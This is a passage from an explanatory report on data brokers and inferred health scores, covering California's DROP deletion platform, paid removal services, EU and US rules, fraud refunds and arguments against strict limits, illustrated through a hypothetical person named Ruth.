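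An investigator can test whether the signal works by loading the same pages with it on and off and comparing the data that leaves the browser. This test would miss any records that a website could later pass on from its own servers. Evidence about the effect on fraud is weaker. The study of Apple's tracking limits linked them to fewer fraud complaints, but other changes in 2021 might explain part of the fall.

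### How the law treats an inference

Rewriting her posts to hide clues won't help Ruth with a score that a broker has already calculated. Her rights over the score depend on how the law classifies a guess about her:

| Rule | What it covers | What it means for a diabetes score |
|---|---|---|
| California's privacy law | Inferences used to build a profile | The person can see it, delete it and opt out of its sale |
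| EU Court of Justice ruling, 2022 | Data that indirectly reveal a sensitive trait | A company needs a special justification, such as explicit consent |
| EU Digital Services Act | Advertisements on online platforms | A platform cannot use the score to choose who sees an advertisement |
| European Commission proposal, 2025 | Data whose holder cannot identify the person | Some companies holding the score under a code might escape the rules |

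The California attorney general said in a 2022 opinion that an inference is personal information if a business derived it from other information about a person and uses it to build a profile, even if the other information came from public records. The business must disclose the inference, but not the method used to make it if that method is a trade secret.

The EU ruling concerned a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. Readers can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name, so the Court held that publishing the names counted as processing sensitive data. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court added that the protection applies even if the information revealed is incorrect. If Ruth lived in Europe, she could object to the score without proving that she doesn't have diabetes.

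It is hard to know how far this approach extends. A partner's name was an easy case because the deduction takes one step. But software can infer something about health from almost any shopping basket, and a supermarket could hardly ask for explicit consent to record every purchase.

The Digital Services Act, which has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, bans advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, even with the user's consent. Campaign groups complained that LinkedIn let advertisers target people by the LinkedIn groups they had joined, which might reveal their politics or health. LinkedIn removed that option in Europe in June 2024, so the rule did change what advertisers could buy. But an interest in sugar-free cooking can still be a proxy for diabetes, so researchers would need to compare sock-puppet audits from before and after the rule to learn whether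 it changed the advertisements people see.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for a company that had no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another company could identify them. A broker that held Ruth's score under a random code might argue that the law didn't apply to it. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject the change. The proposal can't take effect until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text, so an investigator should check which definition applied on the day the company used the data.

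Regulators also need a way to detect inferences. A company can delete a stored score, leaving nothing in its files for an inspector to find, and quickly calculate it again later. California's privacy agency has asked for technical advice on detecting and measuring inferences, according to White in *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike*.

### How California's deletion platform works

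California's Delete Act created a single website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform or DROP, through which a resident can ask every registered broker to delete their data. The California Privacy Protection Agency, known as CalPrivacy, opened it on 1 January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) describes the process for consumers, and CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests* describes it for brokers. If Ruth lives in California, it works like this:

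1. A separate state system checks that she is a resident and tells DROP only the result.
2. She enters her name, date of birth, postcode, email address and phone number. She can add her phone's advertising ID, her car's identification number and an ID for her television.
3. DROP hashes these identifiers immediately and puts them on six lists, such as one of email addresses and another of advertising IDs.
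4. At least once every 45 days, each broker downloads the lists that fit its records, hashes its own identifiers in the same way and looks for matches.
5. If an identifier matches one person, the broker deletes everything about that person that the law does not exempt, including inferences. If it matches several people, the broker keeps the data but can no longer sell or share it.
6. The broker tells its contractors to do the same and reports the result to DROP. It also keeps enough information to recognise Ruth if her data arrives again.

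A 2026 amendment shortens the cycle from 45 days to 30, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026).

As with an access request, a broker can find only records filed under an identifier that Ruth supplies. *DROP Update* (Rosemblat and Andrusov, 2026) reports that by mid-July only a third of requests included an advertising ID, a car's number or a television's ID. Ruth should copy her phone's advertising ID into DROP before she resets or deletes it, because brokers' existing records will still contain the old ID.

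Ruth can look up each broker's answer, though results can take 90 days to appear:

| Status | What the broker reports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | It found her and deleted what the law required | Whether it kept exempt data, and who has copies |
| Exempt | It found her, but the law lets it keep the data | Which data it kept |
| Opted out of sale | The identifier matched several people | Which of them the data describe |
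| Not found | Nothing matched | Whether it has a file under another identifier |
| Pending | It has not processed the request | Whether it is late or still within the deadline |

The broker could give the third answer if Ruth and her father use the same email address. It would then have to stop selling data about either of them, but it could keep the diabetes score in its files.

### Results since August 2026

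DROP had received 345,000 requests by 15 July and more than 550,000 by the beginning of October, when it covered over 650 brokers. PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks* quotes an estimate of 35 million internet users in California, so fewer than 2 per cent of them had signed up. Even if every deletion worked, brokers would still have nearly all their profiles.

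CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reports that 99 per cent of the people who signed up had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70 per cent by 100 or more. The FAQ describes these as results from the first three months, although it appeared about nine weeks after processing began.

These figures are encouraging, but they don't give the share of records that brokers deleted. A hundred brokers are only about 15 per cent of those covered. Deletions by 100 brokers would be an excellent result if 110 held data on a person, but a poor one if 400 did. Brokers also reported the results themselves, and independent audits do not start until 2028.

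Ruth can check whether a broker deleted her data by making one access request before she uses DROP and another afterwards, with the same identifiers each time. If the first answer contains a diabetes score and the second contains no data, the deletion probably worked. If she never saw her file beforehand, an empty answer afterwards is much weaker evidence, because the broker might have failed to find her records.

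Measuring the harm prevented would require an experiment. Researchers could recruit Californians who have not signed up, help a randomly chosen half sign up, and count unwanted calls and attempted frauds in both groups for a year. Comparing people who signed up on their own with everyone else would be misleading, because people who get many sales calls have more reason to sign up.

A broker that fails to process a request faces a fine of $200 for each request and each day. With 550,000 requests, ignoring the platform for one day could in theory cost

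550,000 × $200 = $110 million.

The fines brokers have paid are tiny by comparison. In August and September 2026, CalPrivacy announced settlements with three companies that had failed to register as brokers on time. Cybba, which sells location data and inferences for advertising, paid $52,400, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. SalesIntel, whose products include inferences about people's career changes, paid $36,400, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. The law sets a fine of $200 a day for not registering, so these sums correspond to 262 and 182 days. The third company, in Iowa, had also demanded unnecessary information from people who wanted to opt out, according to Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker*.

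None of these cases involved a failure to process DROP requests, so they don't show how CalPrivacy would punish one. An industry group has asked for limited enforcement in the first year, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California's Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow*. CalPrivacy has imposed much larger fines under the state's general privacy law, including $1.55 million on the car rental company Hertz in November 2026, according to its announcement *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026).

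DROP sends deletion requests only to registered brokers, and even these can be hard to assess. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that some have given the registry incorrect information, which can include the kinds of data they collect and whom they share it with.

### Paying someone else to remove records

People outside California can send deletion or opt-out requests themselves or pay a service to do it. These services mostly target people-search sites, the brokers that show a named person's address, phone number and relatives to anyone who looks. Two tests measured how well they work:

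| | Consumer Reports, 2024 | He and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 32 | 71 |
| Services tested | 7 | 4 |
| When the result was measured | After one week, one month and four months | After 30 days |
| What counted as success | A profile disappeared from one of 13 people-search sites | A record that the service had found was removed |
| Success rate | 4% to 68% after four months | 48% on average |

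Consumer Reports' *Data Defense* recruited volunteers in New York and California who were interested in data privacy. Among the removal services, Optery removed 68 per cent of profiles, EasyOptOuts 65 per cent and Confidently 4 per cent. EasyOptOuts was also the cheapest, at $19.99 a year. When Consumer Reports' staff opted out by hand, 70 per cent of the profiles were gone within a week.

Consumer Reports concluded that removing profiles by hand was more effective than using a removal service. Optery objected that trained privacy professionals had done the manual work, so the test did not show how well ordinary people would do. Optery sells a removal service, but its objection is sound, because Ruth might miss a profile under her maiden name or give up on a confusing form. A fairer test would have randomly assigned volunteers to remove their profiles themselves or use a service, and recorded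 how much time they spent as well as how many profiles were removed.

*Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer test. Volunteers subscribed to Optery, Kanary, Mozilla Monitor or Incogni, then checked whether the records each service had found were about them. Only 41 per cent were. Many of the others probably belonged to people with the same name or date of birth.

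The two results together imply an even lower success rate. Suppose that a service finds 100 records. About 41 describe the customer, and if it removes correct and incorrect records equally often, it removes only

41 × 0.48 ≈ 20

of the customer's own records. A progress report that announces "48 records removed" would look more than twice as good as it should. The true figure could differ if correct records were easier to remove, and it leaves out any records that the service never found. More than three quarters of the volunteers were students, who have had less time than Ruth to accumulate old addresses.

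The number of brokers a service lists on its website is a poor guide to the service's quality. Kanary covered the most brokers of the four but found the fewest records per person. The lists also overlapped little, with only ten of the study's 2,024 brokers appearing on the list of every service the researchers examined.

Before paying, Ruth should search for herself on a dozen people-search sites and save the results. She can repeat the search one month and four months later. She can't use these searches to check whether a marketing broker has deleted her diabetes score, because such brokers don't make their files public.

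### Why deleted records return

A broker that deletes Ruth's record today may buy another file next month that includes her. If it has kept nothing about her, it can't know that she asked to be left out, and it will add her again. Brokers therefore keep a suppression list, a small set of identifiers that they check new data against.

A suppression list fails when the new record has a different identifier. If Ruth's old record had her email address and the new one has only a phone number, the broker may not recognize her. The label can also return without the old record, because the pharmacy still has her purchases, and software that receives them again will probably produce the same wrong label.

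The deletion right does not cover some sources of data. DROP does not apply to data that Ruth gave a company directly, and brokers can keep public records, such as records of who owns a house. Brokers in other states or countries may also have copies. Companies that bought her score have been able to keep it, because California's law has so far exempted data they obtained from someone else. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) explains that this exemption ends on 1 January 2027. After that, Ruth can ask an insurer to delete a score it bought, if she knows which insurer has it.

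Even a slow rate of return adds up. If 5 per cent of the records still missing reappeared each month, then after a year

1 − 0.95¹² = 46 per cent

of the deleted records would be back. A test that stops after a week or a month will therefore overstate the lasting benefit. To learn why a record came back, an investigator should compare it with the saved original. A new address or phone number points to a fresh source, while the same old misspelling suggests that someone restored or resold a copy.

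### Federal limits on the sale of data

The main federal action against brokers has been the FTC's orders on location data. In January 2024 the FTC announced its first ban on selling sensitive location data, against X-Mode Social and its successor Outlogic. Orders against Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla followed. The orders generally stop the companies from selling data that show visits to places such as clinics and places of worship, with exceptions that include national security. The companies must also maintain a list of sensitive places. Mobilewalla also may no longer collect data from advertising auctions for purposes unrelated to those auctions.

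Each order binds only the company it names. A broker with no order against it could still sell Ruth's visits to the diabetes clinic, although it would risk a case of its own. To test compliance, an investigator could ask the named company for a sample of its data and look for phones inside known clinics. Finding none would be good evidence that the filter works, but it would not show that the total trade had shrunk, because buyers might have moved to another broker.

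In December 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a general rule that would have treated brokers that sell information such as income or credit history as credit bureaus under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The rule would have required them to keep the data accurate and sell it only for purposes the law permits, which do not include ordinary marketing. The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

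In late 2026, the federal government still relied on older laws to regulate data brokers. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers data used for decisions such as lending and hiring, and a 2024 law restricts data sales to foreign adversaries. These laws may not cover a predicted illness that is used only to sell glucose monitors.

Connecticut, Maryland, Oregon and Virginia have gone further by banning the sale of certain sensitive data, according to Consumer Reports. In 2026, California's legislature passed a broader ban, AB 1542, which covered data including health information, precise location and religious beliefs, but the governor vetoed it.

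### Controlling who sees an advertisement

Ruth can use a platform's advertising settings to tell it not to use some of the data it has, but this doesn't delete the data or correct a broker's file. She should look for separate controls for data about her activity on the platform, data about her activity on other websites and the lists that advertisers upload, because switching off one may leave the others on. As with ChatGPT, she would need many alternating tests to tell whether a setting had made a difference.

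Advertiser verification protects people without requiring them to change anything. The platform checks who is paying and, for financial products, whether a regulator has authorised the company. Google introduced this for financial advertising in Britain in 2021. It later said that reports of scam advertisements there had fallen markedly, but gave no figure. Reports are as weak a measure here as they were for Meta. A fraudster turned away by one platform can go to another.

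A better measure would compare random samples of the advertisements that people in the country saw before and after the rule began. Sampling several platforms and at least one neighbouring country would help show whether the scams had moved. Verifying an advertiser's identity also doesn't reveal whether its product is genuine, so verification would have stopped few of Epsilon's clients if they had used their real company names.

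### Checking a caller

Consent rules and opt-outs restrain companies that want to obey the law, but fraudsters ignore them. A remedy for scam calls therefore has to work even if the caller knows a lot about Ruth.

People who get a call from someone claiming to be from their insurer should hang up and call the number on their insurance card. They shouldn't use a number the caller gives them or press redial, because the caller may have faked the number on the screen. If the call came in on a landline, it is safer to call back from another phone, because in some places a caller who stays on the line can keep the connection open and pretend to be the insurer answering.

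By ringing the insurer herself, Ruth can check whether the caller works there. His knowledge of her policy shows only that he has her data. The same check works against a cloned voice, because Ruth can ring her relative on the number she already has. It fails if she gets the number from a scam advertisement at the top of a search page, or if criminals have taken over the relative's phone. It also doesn't protect her from a genuine company selling a bad plan.

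To measure the benefit of training people to call back, researchers could train a random half of consenting volunteers, phone everyone some months later with a harmless imitation of a scam, and compare the share in each half who hand over information. Asking people whether they would call back measures only what they remember of the advice.

### Making banks repay the victims of fraud

American law generally requires banks to refund transfers that a thief makes without the customer's permission, but it protects customers much less when a fraudster persuades them to send the money themselves.

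Since 7 October 2024, Britain has required banks to refund most people who are tricked into transferring money to a scammer. The rule covers bank transfers within the country, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, so the receiving bank has a reason to close accounts that fraudsters use. A bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

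Britain's Payment Systems Regulator reported that victims got back 86 per cent of the money lost in cases the rule covered during its first three months. In 2023, banks refunded 62 per cent of losses from such frauds, mostly under a voluntary code, according to the trade body UK Finance. The difference between the two figures doesn't measure the rule's effect, because the 2023 figure includes payments that the rule would not cover.

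A refund repairs the victim's loss without necessarily preventing the fraud. UK Finance reported that the number of cases fell by 8 per cent in the first half of 2025, compared with a year earlier, while the money lost rose by 12 per cent to £257.5 million. Dividing one change by the other gives

1.12 / 0.92 = 1.22,

so the average loss rose by about 22 per cent. Banks may have become better at stopping small frauds, or criminals may have concentrated on larger ones. These national totals cannot separate the rule's effect from everything else that changed.

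British banks pay for frauds that often begin on social networks, which lose less money from them. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a law that would make platforms compensate banks for refunding fraud victims if the platform knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. Platforms would also have to check that companies advertising financial services are authorised. Under such a rule, Ruth's bank would need evidence of which advertisement she saw and when the platform learned it was fraudulent, so she should save the advertisement before reporting it.

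### The case against strict limits

Advertising pays for many free services, and advertisers pay more when they can recognise the audience. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (2020), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du, found that advertisements shown to Americans who had opted out of behavioural targeting sold for 52 per cent less than those shown to comparable users who had not. If everyone opted out, some free websites might close or start charging.

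The 52 per cent figure comes from a market in which advertisers could choose to buy ads shown to tracked users instead. If nobody could be tracked, some of the money spent on those ads would probably return to the same websites. The figure therefore does not predict what a universal limit on tracking would cost publishers. It does show that publishers have a financial interest in tracking, and that a rule applied to only some websites would put those websites at a disadvantage.

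Small businesses have a stronger objection to limits on advertising data. Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues ran an experiment on Meta's platforms with tens of thousands of advertisers. Removing data about people's activity on other websites raised the median cost of winning a customer by about a third, and small advertisers were hurt most. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, but the experimental design is good. A large retailer can fall back on its own customer records and well-known name, which a new company selling meals for diabetics doesn't have.

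NAI's *AB 1542* (2026), a letter from a trade group of advertising-technology companies, makes a related objection to California's proposed ban, which would have forbidden the sale of sensitive data even with the person's consent. NAI argues that this would restrict useful health advertising and location services and benefit the largest technology platforms. The group prefers a rule that allows such sales only if the person opts in.

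A ban on selling data barely affects large platforms that collect their own data and sell access to the audience. Lawmakers can deal with this by also restricting how companies use sensitive data, as the EU's advertising ban does. Relying on consent is a weaker proposal, since a single click on a form can cover hundreds of unnamed "partners". Consumer Reports argues that people need protection by default, and that businesses which require data to provide a service should not sell it "behind our backs".

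The objections also apply more strongly to some limits than to others. The Meta experiment tested data that advertisers' own websites supplied to the platform, while the 2019 tests found that brokers' segments often added little. A ban on selling predicted illnesses would probably cost small advertisers much less than a ban on measuring which advertisements lead to sales, but it would also do less to reduce tracking.

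Brokers' data can also help detect fraud. When someone opens a bank account in Ruth's name, the bank can check whether the address and phone number have belonged to her for years. If brokers deleted every record, the bank would lose that check, and a thief might find it easier to impersonate people who had asked for privacy.

California's Delete Act, as it appears in the California Legislature's *AB 883* (2026), lets a broker refuse to delete data that it reasonably needs for certain purposes, including security and fraud prevention. The broker cannot then use that data for marketing. An address history could qualify, but a bank seems unlikely to need a diabetes score to check Ruth's identity.

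Data kept for fraud checks can still leak, and criminals have posed as legitimate clients to get it. A broker could reduce this risk by answering a bank's question with "match" or "no match" instead of sending the person's whole record. An auditor could check whether the broker obeys the limit on marketing by taking people whose status is "exempt" and looking for them in the lists the broker has sold to advertisers since their requests.
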